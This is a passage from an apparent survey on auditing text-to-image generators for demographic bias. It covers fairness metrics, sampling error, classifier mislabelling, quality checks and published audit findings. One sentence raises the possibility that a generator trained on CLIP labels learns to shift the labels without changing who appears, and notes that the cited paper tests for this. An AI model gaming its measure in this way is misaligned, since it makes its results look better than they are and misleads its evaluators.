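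In their survey, Smith and colleagues criticise most papers that aim for a 50/50 split for not explaining why that split is fair. They also object that most papers measure the distance from a target without deciding how much distance is acceptable, so any reduction can pass for success. They call this approach target fairness and contrast it with threshold fairness, which adds a tolerance band and a pass-or-fail rule. A tolerance band is useful only if the measurement is precise enough to show whether a generator falls within it.

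### What the common metrics can detect

Each metric below turns a set of shares into one number. The examples use the 100 invented doctors from earlier (42 lighter-skinned men, 38 darker-skinned men, 18 lighter-skinned women and 2 darker-skinned women), with equal shares as the target.

The deviation ratio, in the form that *RespoDiff* uses, is

Δ = max_c |N_c/N − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

where N_c is the number of images in group c, N the total number of images and C the number of groups. It finds the group furthest from an equal share and rescales the gap, so that 0 means equal shares and 1 means that only one group appears. For gender, the doctors score |0.8 − 0.5| / 0.5 = 0.6.

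Fairness discrepancy is the straight-line distance between the target shares p̄ and the generator's shares p:

FD = √ Σ_c (p̄_c − p_c)²

For gender this is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. *FairGen* (2024) allows any target shares, not only equal ones. Both *FairGen* and *Balancing Act* (2024) average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels, so a generator whose faces all looked androgynous, each scoring 50% male and 50% female, would get a perfect result.

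Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

The Shannon entropy H of the shares of C groups is 0 when only one group appears and reaches its maximum, log₂ C, when the shares are equal. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals log₂ C − H when the target is equal shares.

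The Wasserstein distance is the least movement that would turn one distribution P into another, Q:

W₁(P, Q) = min_γ E|x − y|

Here γ is a plan that moves images from their current groups x to new groups y, and |x − y| is the distance between the two groups. To reach an even gender split, 30 of the 100 doctors would have to change from men to women, so W₁ is 0.30. The measure suits age bands, because a move from young to old can count for more than a move from young to middle-aged. Ethnic groups have no such order, so the auditor has to choose the distances between them. Shukla and colleagues rescale W₁ to run from 0 to 1 and apply it to one attribute at a time.

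All four formulas work on any set of groups. If an auditor counts men and women, and separately counts lighter- and darker-skinned people, the results depend only on the marginal shares. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on one of its generators, takes this approach with perceived gender, age and skin tone. If the auditor counts the four combinations instead, the results depend on the joint distribution. This table shows the results of both methods for the original generator. It also shows the results for the four combinations from two of the other invented generators, one with skewed shares but no correlation (48, 32, 12 and 8) and one with even shares but a strong correlation (10, 40, 40 and 10).

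| Metric | Original, gender only | Original, skin colour only | Original, four groups | Skewed, no correlation, four groups | Even, strong correlation, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation ratio | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Fairness discrepancy | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

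(For the four groups, the Wasserstein distance counts one unit for each attribute that has to change.)

Counting the four groups reveals the problem in the last column, which separate scores for gender and skin colour would miss. However, the count does not isolate the correlation. The original generator, with an odds ratio of 8.1, gets the same score as the uncorrelated one on three of the four metrics. The exact ties are specific to these numbers, but any distance from equal shares combines skew and correlation in one figure. The deviation ratio gives its best score to the generator with the strongest correlation.

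Entropy can separate the two. When attributes are independent, their entropies add up to the entropy of their combinations. Otherwise the combinations have less entropy than that sum, and the difference, called mutual information, measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0.08 bits (0.72 + 0.97 − 1.61) for the original doctors, 0.28 bits for the even but correlated generator, and 0 for the uncorrelated one. An audit of correlated bias should therefore report mutual information or an odds ratio as well as the distance from the target.

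Averaging over prompts can hide a correlation too. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a generator that depicts every nurse and dancer as a woman and every doctor and engineer as a man. If a metric lets these opposite skews cancel, it gives a bias of zero even though gender and occupation are perfectly correlated. Taking the absolute deviation for each occupation before averaging avoids this.

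Jung and colleagues designed a metric with combinations in mind. They compare generated people with a reference set on every selection of ℓ attributes and keep the largest gap:

MPR = max over selections of ℓ attributes of 2 × TV

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The metric checks single attributes at ℓ = 1, pairs at ℓ = 2, and triples at ℓ = 3. The earlier example of four kinds of doctor, in which every pair of attributes was independent but no older darker-skinned woman appeared, would score 0 at ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2, but 1 at ℓ = 3.

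Jung and colleagues also used the metric to test debiasing methods on a set of professions. FairDiffusion, set up to correct only gender, reduced the average gap from 1.18 to 0.27 for gender, but only from 1.89 to 1.32 for gender, age and race together. Some of the remaining gap must come from the overall shares of age and race groups, which FairDiffusion was not set up to change, so the 1.32 doesn't measure how much correlation was left.

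### How many images a combination needs

Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations. Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use categories of this kind. With equal shares, each combination would have 1/24 of the images, or 4.2%. *MIST* (2024), a paper on editing combinations of attributes, measured its results on 500 images, which would give about 21 images per combination here. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in n images is

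1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.042 × 0.958/500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Any measured share from about 2.4% to 5.9% would be compatible with the target. A combination that the generator produced at half the intended rate would still land in that range about a quarter of the time. And with 24 combinations to check, a perfectly even generator would on average have about one outside the range by chance.

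With the same 500 images, the margin of error for a 50% share of women is 4.4 points, less than a tenth of the share. For one of the 24 combinations, the margin is more than two fifths of the share. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 6,100 images for every prompt. Pooling images from many prompts requires fewer images per prompt, but opposite patterns in different occupations could then cancel out.

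Smaller samples are common. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) uses 60 images per prompt for gender and 160 for eight combinations of gender and race. The increase is sensible, but the margin of error for one prompt is still about 5 percentage points on an expected share of 12.5%. With 48 images, a perfectly even generator would produce no images of about three of the 24 combinations by chance.

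Small samples also make generators look more biased than they are, because these metrics count a deviation in either direction as bias. With 20 images, a generator that produces women and men with equal probability has an average deviation ratio of 0.18 for gender. Scores from 20 images therefore can't be compared with scores from 1,000 images without a correction.

Generating enough images to measure every group becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes can produce over 7 billion groups, and that measuring all of them would take roughly as many images as there are people. They suggest limiting how many attributes the metric combines at once. This makes the estimates more reliable, but the metric can miss gaps that appear only in larger combinations.

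### Labelling errors

A classifier can be accurate on average and still report the wrong share. Teo and colleagues give the relation. If w is the true share of women, a the chance that the classifier labels a woman correctly and b the same chance for a man, the expected measured share is

m = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

When prompted for the face of "an individual", Stable Diffusion produced women 18.6% of the time. CLIP classified 20.3% of the faces as women, although its average accuracy was about 98.7%. Men were so common that misclassifying a small share of them noticeably inflated the count of women. Solving the formula for w corrects the estimate to 18.7%.

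Measurement errors can be larger than the improvements that papers report. Teo and colleagues cite three debiasing methods for older image generators with relative improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, but even their most accurate classifier was off by about 5% in a comparable test.

Accuracy also differs by group. Lyu and colleagues found that FairFace correctly labelled 98.7% of men but 88.3% of women in generated images. By the formula above, if exactly half of a generator's images showed women, the measured share would be about 45%.

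The reported accuracy of classifiers for race and age depends heavily on the test. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked classifiers on 1,832 generated faces whose prompts named the race and gender. FairFace and CLIP identified race correctly in 95–96% of cases. In *BiasIG* (2026), where ten annotators labelled 1,000 generated images, CLIP's accuracy was 87.2% for sex, 71.4% for race and 37.9% for age. Prompts that name a group probably produce more typical faces, which would make the steering paper's test easier. An audit of open prompts also has to classify less typical faces.

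An audit that needs several labels for each person is more likely to get at least one wrong. At the rates reported in *BiasIG*, CLIP would label sex, race and age all correctly for only about 24% of people if its errors were independent. Under the same assumption, the figure would be about 94% for a vision-language model that the *BiasIG* team fine-tuned on FairFace data. Errors can also favour one label. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. That paper uses CLIP's labels to train the generator, which might therefore learn to change the labels without changing who appears to be in the picture. To check for this, the paper repeats its main measurements with FairFace and a vision-language model.

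Even random classifier errors make attributes look less correlated than they are, because they move more people from large groups into small ones than the other way. Suppose a classifier gets gender wrong for 5% of the 100 doctors and skin colour wrong for 5%, independently of everything else. On average, the audit would record 40.6 lighter-skinned men, 36.4 darker-skinned men, 18.4 lighter-skinned women and 4.6 darker-skinned women. The odds ratio falls from 8.1 to 3.6, and the smallest group seems more than twice as large as it is. Most of the extra darker-skinned women are men whose gender the classifier got wrong.

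Errors that depend on both attributes can have the opposite effect. If a generator produces images of 25 people in each of the four groups, and the classifier labels a fifth of the darker-skinned women as men but makes no other mistakes, the audit would report an odds ratio of 1.5 when the true ratio is 1. To correct this, the auditor would need the classifier's accuracy for each combination of gender and ethnicity, not just for each gender and each ethnicity separately.

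Human labels are also imperfect. Girrbach and colleagues found that people agreed only moderately on ethnicity in web images, and generated faces can be at least as ambiguous. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two people who coded videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 always agreed on gender but agreed on race or ethnicity in only 68% of cases. The researchers dropped race from their analysis.

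Most audits also classify everyone as either a woman or a man. Lyu and colleagues did so because the tools they tested offer only those two labels, and they acknowledge that this risks marginalising non-binary people. Appearance is a poor guide to whether someone is non-binary, so a 50/50 score doesn't measure whether the generator ever depicts non-binary people.

Many recent audits use vision-language models as judges. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with two other judges 82% and 91% of the time. This is reassuring, but models can share the same mistakes, so a comparison with people is more informative. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), human and model ratings of stereotypes in images correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but only at 0.51 to 0.60 for the remaining categories. Automated scores are therefore less trustworthy for less visible attributes.

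### Checking that the pictures still work

A debiasing method can improve its score by damaging the images. Suppose that after an edit, 100 pictures of doctors show 30 men, 30 women and 40 blurs or empty rooms. An audit that drops unusable images would report a perfect gender balance. Unedited generators also produce unusable images. In Lyu and colleagues' study, an average of 12.48% of images from three unedited generators showed no person, several people or someone whose gender the annotators couldn't tell.

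How a tool handles such images can matter more than how well it recognises gender. One variant of CLIP in that study discards images when its confidence is low. It discarded 80.9% of the clear images and overestimated one generator's bias by 26.95%, even though it labelled 98.2% of the remaining clear images correctly. Lyu and colleagues got more accurate results by using a face detector to remove unusable images before CLIP labelled the rest.

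The most direct quality check is to count how many images show the requested subject. Shukla and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether each image contained a person. It detected one in 92.8% of images from ITI-GEN, an existing debiasing method, and 99% of images from their own method. For occupations, the auditor also needs to know whether the person still looks like a doctor or a plumber. *RespoDiff* measures how well images match prompts that name a profession.

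CLIP scores automate this comparison by measuring the similarity between the vectors for the prompt and the image. They are easy to compute but reflect CLIP's associations. If CLIP links "doctor" more closely with men, replacing men with women could lower the score even when the pictures are just as good.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures the quality of a whole set of images. It uses an image-recognition network to extract features from the generated images and from a reference set, then compares the averages and spread of those features. Lower scores are better. The score depends partly on who appears in the reference set, so a generator can score worse for producing more women if the reference set is mostly men. *Balancing Act* addresses this with a reference set balanced by attribute.

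Korada and colleagues show why both kinds of score are necessary. Their method groups images by similarity and steers the generator toward a more even spread over the groups. With two groups, which largely matched gender, fairness discrepancy for gender fell from 0.317 to 0.009 and FID improved slightly, from 72.37 to 70.52. With more groups, meant to cover race and age as well, fairness discrepancy for gender was still only 0.015, but FID worsened to 87.08 and the combined score for race, age and gender fell only from 0.385 to 0.297. The gender score alone shows neither the loss in quality nor how small the combined gain was.

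Averaging the scores can conceal the same trade-off. *FairImagen* reports fairness, prompt match and picture quality separately, but also reports their average, in which a large gain in fairness can offset worse pictures. Separate scores can also hide a problem if each covers all images together. If darker-skinned women make up 2% of the output, their pictures could be much worse than the rest with almost no effect on the overall CLIP score. Testing for performance parity therefore requires checking quality for each combination of groups, and the shortage of images that makes each combination's share hard to measure also limits these checks.

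## What audits find for gender, occupation, ethnicity and culture

The largest recent audits of image generators measure little besides perceived gender. They use far more prompts than earlier studies did. Across these audits, open prompts about machines, money or heavy work mostly produce images of men, while those about care, children or clothes mostly produce images of women. Results for individual generators differ between audits, and a few familiar stereotypes have reversed. Ethnicity has received less attention, and hardly any audits report how it combines with gender.

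### Everyday scenes

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tests five open models from the Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX families on 3,217 prompts that do not mention gender. The prompts cover 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The activities came from US crowd workers who described what they had been doing recently. Each prompt had five wordings ("a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague"), and each model generated 40 images per wording.

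A vision-language model then labelled the gender of each person from a cropped image, so that a kitchen or a garage in the background would have less influence on the label. The team discarded images without a recognisable man or woman and images that showed both. That left about 2.29 million of 3.2 million. These are the shares of women in some of the most skewed groups of prompts, averaged over the five models:

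| Prompts about | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8%, computer games 9% |
| Places | schools 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
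| Occupations | nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90% | installers 0%, construction 1%, railways 1% |

Objects produced the mildest skew, with most prompts giving around 40% women. Occupations, which most bias research uses, produced the strongest, and most job titles gave almost only men. Household chores were less polarised than paid work. Women made up 68% of the people doing laundry and 66% of those washing dishes, but only 34% of people in prompts about regular work and 24% in prompts about making or worrying about money.

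These figures cover only images that show one gender. The filter removed pictures that show both, as a picture of a birthday party or a classroom reasonably might. But the range from 0% to 96% is far too wide for the filter to explain. The range also shows that the bias is largely a correlation between gender and scene. If a developer raised the share of women by the same amount in every scene, the pictures of mowing would become more balanced and the pictures of baby care less balanced.

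### Occupations, and some reversals

Commercial generators follow the same pattern. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, written at the company that makes the testing software, used 25 stereotypically male professions, 25 stereotypically female ones and 25 with no strong gender association. In the summer of 2025, men made up 93.0% of the images for the male professions, 22.5% for the female ones and 68.3% for the rest. The average shares of men in US labour data were 81%, 17% and 50%. Comparing the male and female professions, these figures give an odds ratio between gender and type of profession of about 46 in the images and 21 in the labour data.

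A generator's overall share of men is a poor measure of how strongly it links gender to occupation, because skews toward men in some professions offset skews toward women in others. Across all the professions, Runway's Gen-4 produced 46.7% men, Google's Imagen 4 52.0%, and Recraft V3 73.3%.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that, across four versions of Stable Diffusion, men appeared in 57.6% of the images for ten historically female occupations. Cleaners, florists and hair stylists were mostly men in every version, although the majorities for florists and hair stylists were sometimes within the margin of error. Women are 82% of US social workers but were 22% of those generated by version 2.1. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, generated a smaller share of men for the historically female occupations (45%) than Stable Diffusion XL (65.5%), but it also generated the highest share of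 men among pilots, at 98%.

This is hard to reconcile with the everyday-scenes audit, which also included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and found about 90% women across a group of social jobs. The prompts were worded differently, but differences in measurement may matter more. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used a classifier setting that returns a gender even when the software finds no face, and one author checked 50 of the labels by eye. All the images were 512 pixels wide, half the width the two newest versions were designed for. The general lean toward men is probably real, but the reversal for individual female occupations needs a second measurement.

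Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) report a better-supported reversal in *Beyond the Prompt*. They used six open models to generate portraits of five hospital professions, with either no adjective in the prompt or one of four ("aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral"). They generated 100 images per combination and labelled all 15,000 by hand. The table gives the percentage of men, averaged over the five wordings.

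| Generator | Nurse | Paramedic | Hospital director | Cardiologist | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 85 | 93 | 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 0 | 93 | 43 | 96 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0 | 67 | 85 | 92 | 92 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 63 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0 | 9 | 17 | 73 | 23 |

The paper's counts show that 77% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons and 83% of its hospital directors are women, although the abstract describes surgeons as predominantly male in all the models. FLUX.1-dev's nurses are all women, as in the other five models, and its cardiologists are mostly men. FLUX.1-dev's overall share of women is very different from Qwen-Image's, but gender still depends heavily on the profession.

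In some models, the adjectives greatly changed the share of men. FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were 5% men in a "beautiful portrait" and 67% men in a "corporate portrait". HiDream's hospital directors were 72% men with no adjective and 15% men with "beautiful". The word describes the portrait, not the director, but the generator seems to respond to what "beautiful" usually appears with in captions. In Qwen-Image, the adjectives hardly changed the results, except for paramedics.

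### A person with no occupation

When the prompt names no occupation, the default gender can flip. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated 1,344 images with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They collected half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, to limit the effect of any temporary quirk of a platform, and the gender counts combine both dates. Each cell below gives the percentage of women among 64 portraits.

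| Platform | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48 | 45 | 28 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84 | 88 | 42 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88 | 81 | 0 |

The researchers had expected more men than women for "person" and found the opposite. They suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias, which is possible but untested. Adding "warm" to the prompt made no clear difference. Adding "competent" multiplied the odds of a man by about nine, and Stable Diffusion XL produced no women at all with that word.

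In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Stable Diffusion XL produced the highest share of men of any version tested, at 81% across 20 occupations. Yet the same model tends to show a woman when prompted for a "person", so a developer can't measure a single gender default once and then offset it.

The other 768 images came from prompts for "a man" or "a woman" and were used to examine which attributes vary with gender. Women's faces filled 10% of the image, compared with 13% for men's. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average, compared with 5.6 for men, and smiled more intensely on the two platforms where people smiled at all. Everyone smiled in DALL·E's portraits, and almost nobody did in Midjourney's. Stable Diffusion XL showed no gap in face size, and Midjourney showed no clear gap in head tilt. Generating equal numbers of men and women would not remove any of these differences.

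In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) compared the January 2026 versions of two widely used commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestrio ran four near-synonymous prompts 400 times each on both generators: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all with the word "photorealistic". Women appeared in 94% of Nano Banana's images, and men in 71% of GPT Image's.

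GPT Image's figure is an average of very different results. The prompt "a human being" gave 99% men, and "someone" gave 73% women. Nano Banana gave at least 86% women for all four prompts. Both generators also favoured young adults, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Nano Banana and 31.7 for GPT Image.

### The white default, and the missing table

The two generators in Balestrio's audit differed in the gender of the people they depicted but produced a similar ethnic mix. A classifier labelled about 96% of the people in Nano Banana's images and 97% of those in GPT Image's as White. It labelled nobody in Nano Banana's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

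Other audits found more variation, at least for occupations. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) generated 21,140 images with five models, using English and German prompts for 151 occupations. With the English prompts, the share of White faces ranged from 43% in DALL·E 3 to 91% in Playground v2.5. FLUX.1-dev also leaned toward women, which supports the result for hospital professions. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 59% of the people were White and 0.7% were Indian. The White share rose slightly over the generations, from 57% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also had the fewest men of the four models, so the model least skewed by gender was the most skewed by ethnicity.

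These figures don't show the share of Black women, for example. Klassert and colleagues report gender and ethnicity in separate tables. For DALL·E 3's English prompts, about half of the people were women, and 57% of all the people were not White. By the limits on overlapping groups given earlier, women who are not White could make up anywhere from 7% to 50% of the people. The team's classifier labelled both attributes and the dataset is public, so researchers could calculate the combined shares without generating new images.

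When one attribute is heavily skewed, an audit can show a problem with combinations without counting them separately. Only 4% of the people Nano Banana generated were not White, so women who are not White can make up at most 4% of the total, which fails an equal-shares target.

The audits that do look at combinations cover fragments of the table:

- Balestrio measured skin tone as well as gender. For the prompt "a person", Nano Banana's average skin tone was over 1.6 points darker than GPT Image's on a ten-point scale, although the classifier called nearly everyone White in both. On Nano Banana, the prompts with the most women also had darker average skin. Balestrio notes that blush and warm make-up may explain part of this link, and a comparison of averages for four prompts is weak evidence about individual images anyway.
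- *Newer Is Not Fairer* breaks ethnicity down by occupation. White people were 47% of social workers and 69% of judges. It does not split those figures by gender.
- Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, in an older comparison of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 that *The Digital Mirror* (2025) summarises, found a noticeable lack of darker-skinned women in all three.

This last finding most closely matches the invented generator with 2 darker-skinned women among 100 doctors, but developers have long since replaced the models it covers.

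### The language of the prompt

BAFIS also shows how much the people change when the user writes in another language. These are the percentages of White faces:

| Generator | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43 | 46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68 | 97 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70 | 81 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87 | 94 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91 | 88 |

The jump in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium probably occurred because German captions mostly accompany pictures from German-speaking countries, so prompting in German has much the same effect as naming one of those countries. The researchers did not test this explanation. DALL·E 3 barely changed, perhaps because it rewrites prompts before generating images and translates German ones into English in the process.

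The gender figures are harder to interpret. Women made up 14% of the people shown in construction and maintenance jobs with English prompts and 30% with German ones, which the researchers take as a reduction in bias. But the German set includes explicitly feminine job titles, which would raise the share of women in any generator that follows instructions. With plain job titles alone, Playground v2.5 produced about 70% men in English and over 80% in German.

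Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tried harder to separate grammar from bias in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*. Their benchmark, MAGBIG, has 3,630 prompts about 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Native speakers corrected the translations. In the five languages with gendered nouns, the plain prompt uses the masculine form, which by convention can refer to anyone. A second version avoids the job title, for example "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". A third uses the feminine title where the language has one.

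The team generated 100 faces per prompt with each of five multilingual models, over 1.8 million images in all, and measured the average distance from an even split:

MAD = (1/|X|) Σ |P(x) − 0.5|

P(x) is the share of one gender for prompt x, and X is the set of prompts. The score is 0.5 if every prompt gives only one gender. With 100 images per prompt, choosing the gender in each image by a fair coin flip would give a score of about 0.04.

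All five models were well above that level. In one example, the same model with the same starting noise produced nearly identical pictures for "doctor" and "Doktor", but the doctor's apparent gender differed. The scores across languages did not clearly follow grammatical gender. MultiFusion was substantially more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages mark gender on job titles. Prompts in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, which do not mark gender on nouns, also produced skewed results.

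Descriptions without a job title reduced the bias on average but never removed it. The resulting pictures also matched the occupation slightly less well and more often lacked a visible face. German has another neutral form, the gender star, which joins the masculine and feminine titles, as in "Jurist*in" (lawyer). Using it changed some of the people pictured from men to women, but rarely the reverse. Friedrich and colleagues trace this to the text encoder, which splits the word into a stem, a star and a feminine ending, so the ending has most of the effect. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women, which shows that the models can draw a female firefighter even though they don't by default.

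Low bias scores can be misleading. Some models accepted prompts in languages they had not been trained on, and their measured gender bias in those languages was close to chance. The images were almost random and often contained no face, so the gender balance arose because the models failed to interpret the prompts.

MAGBIG does not measure ethnicity, and BAFIS covers only two languages. It is therefore unknown whether German prompts change the ethnicity of generated women as much as that of generated men.

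### What comes with a nationality

A prompt that names an ethnicity or a country leaves other attributes, such as attractiveness, unspecified. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested attractiveness in 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They include GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, which makes this the most current of the audits. The prompts combined 14 ethnic or national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, with five images per prompt, and never mentioned looks.

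Three automated models scored the faces. The highest-ranked groups differed between models, but all three ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. On the two main measures, White faces scored above Black and Nigerian faces in every generator.

The scoring models may be biased, since they learned from human ratings, so the researchers also scored photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. The gap was also larger for generated faces on the other two measures. A constant bias in the scoring would have affected both sets equally, so at least part of the gap comes from the generators. Most of the gap remained on the two main measures after the researchers adjusted for skin lightness, apparent age, hair, make-up and other visible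 features.

National terms produced different scores from broader ones. Nigerian faces scored below Black faces, Mexican below Hispanic or Latino, and Indian below South Asian, while Korean faces scored above East Asian ones on the two main measures. The name of a country conveys something besides skin colour, but the scores don't show what it is. They also agree only moderately with human judgements (correlations of 0.48 to 0.61). The design crosses ethnicity, sex and occupation, but the main results for ethnic groups average over sex and occupation. Each generator produced five images for each combination, such as a Nigerian female doctor.

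Older studies found that image models link nationality and region to skin colour and to how women are portrayed. Balestrio reports that Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men, and that the model sexualised women from non-Western regions. Wolfe and Caliskan found that models like CLIP associate being American with being White, and that a generator guided by CLIP could lighten the skin of a Black person in a starting image when the prompt named a nationality.

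None of the audits in this section counts clothing, setting or wealth by nationality, although these are the attributes most people would think of first under "culture". The topics that accompany each group in LAION-400M give reason to expect strong correlations. These attributes are harder to measure than gender because the right answer is often unclear.

### Correlations that belong to the concept

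Some concepts require certain attributes to occur together. A quinceañera is a Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday, so the word specifies gender, age and cultural setting. The correlation between these attributes is constitutive, meaning that a picture without it, such as one with a middle-aged man as the guest of honour, would no longer show a quinceañera.

Skin colour and family wealth, by contrast, vary among girls who have quinceañeras, and the parties take place in both rented halls and back gardens. If a generator gave nearly all of the girls the same skin tone and an expensive ballroom, it would be adding a stereotype.

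A useful test for stereotypes is to change an attribute and ask whether the picture still fits the prompt. A Japanese accountant can wear a suit, so a generator that usually adds a kimono has picked up a stereotype. Tea, however, is part of the definition of a tea ceremony, so a picture without it would no longer fit. The test depends on meaning, and frequencies alone cannot replace it because a strong correlation in the training data may reflect either the definition of a ceremony or the habits of travel photographers.

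Many cases fall in between. Red is customary for brides in much of India, but plenty of Indian brides wear other colours, and Christian brides often wear white. To represent them accurately, a generator would have to show red more often for Indian brides than for brides elsewhere, but not every time. The right share depends on the region, the religion and the decade.

This undermines independence, the simplest target for a joint distribution. Independence, meaning an odds ratio of 1, is at least defensible for gender and skin colour among doctors. But if a generator puts 60 of 100 Nigerian doctors and 1 of 100 German doctors in traditional dress, the odds ratio is about 149. That looks like a stereotype for doctors at work, though a large ratio could be accurate for wedding guests. The target has to depend on the occasion as well as the nationality, which multiplies the number of cells to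 fill.

Attributes can also become independent in an unwelcome way, because removing a correlation does not determine which of their values remain. If doctors, shopkeepers and wedding guests of every nationality all wore Western clothes, dress would be independent of nationality, but local dress would have disappeared.

Real-world statistics are less useful for culture than for occupations. Governments count how many surgeons are women, but not how often Nigerians wear traditional dress on a weekday, and a national average would blur hundreds of ethnic groups. Statistics on wealth exist, but matching them would mean showing people from poor countries as poor most of the time, which is the depiction many critics object to. Friedrich and colleagues write that no single reference distribution is correct even for gender, since real distributions differ between countries and user groups. For culture,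 people also disagree about which attributes should vary at all, even when they belong to the culture being depicted.

### What the images do to viewers

People are poor at spotting a skewed distribution from a few pictures. BAFIS collected 1,377 votes through a website where visitors saw up to four images from each of two unnamed models and chose which was less biased, which looked better and which matched the prompt. Overall, DALL·E 3 did best on bias, in line with its more even counts. But in English, visitors rated Midjourney 6.1 marginally better on bias, although 70% of its faces were White, compared with 43% of DALL·E 3's. Because visitors judged the images against their own idea of what society expects, the votes are better evidence about perception than about the models.

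Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether such images change what people believe. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men, although men of all ethnicities hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. They then showed 100 participants photographs of six real people at a time, one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), balanced for age and attractiveness. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager, 100 times before seeing generated images and 100 times after.

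Before exposure, participants picked the White man 32% of the time, about twice the one-in-six rate expected by chance. They then viewed the generated images of managers, three per trial, and afterwards chose White men significantly more often. Their choices did not shift in a control condition that used pictures of fractals.

The six options make this one of the few studies in which the outcome is a combination of gender and ethnicity. The fractal control rules out simple repetition as the cause, but it does not show what effect a balanced set of managers would have had. The test also does not show how long the shift lasts.

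A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that viewers may not notice the influence. In it, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside algorithms that were accurate, biased or noisy. The biased algorithm shifted participants' own later estimates in its direction as strongly as the accurate one improved them, yet participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. Judging moving dots is very different from judging faces, but the finding fits with the trouble BAFIS visitors had.

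Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing retouched or generated faces changes how people judge real job candidates. They asked 570 US adults to rate applicants for a customer-service job. Some of the profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them or generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Mixed in among these were the same 12 real candidates for everyone. Participants who saw generated faces advanced 72.5% of these 12 candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates slightly less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

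The researchers picked generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive, with an average of 5.75 on a seven-point scale against 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. The retouching was much milder, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of beauty from the effect of being generated. The generated faces also differed demographically from the real ones. Typical output, seen in passing, might have a smaller effect or none. The experiment does show that seeing a set of generated people can lower the ratings of real people who are not in it.

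## Editing one concept at a time

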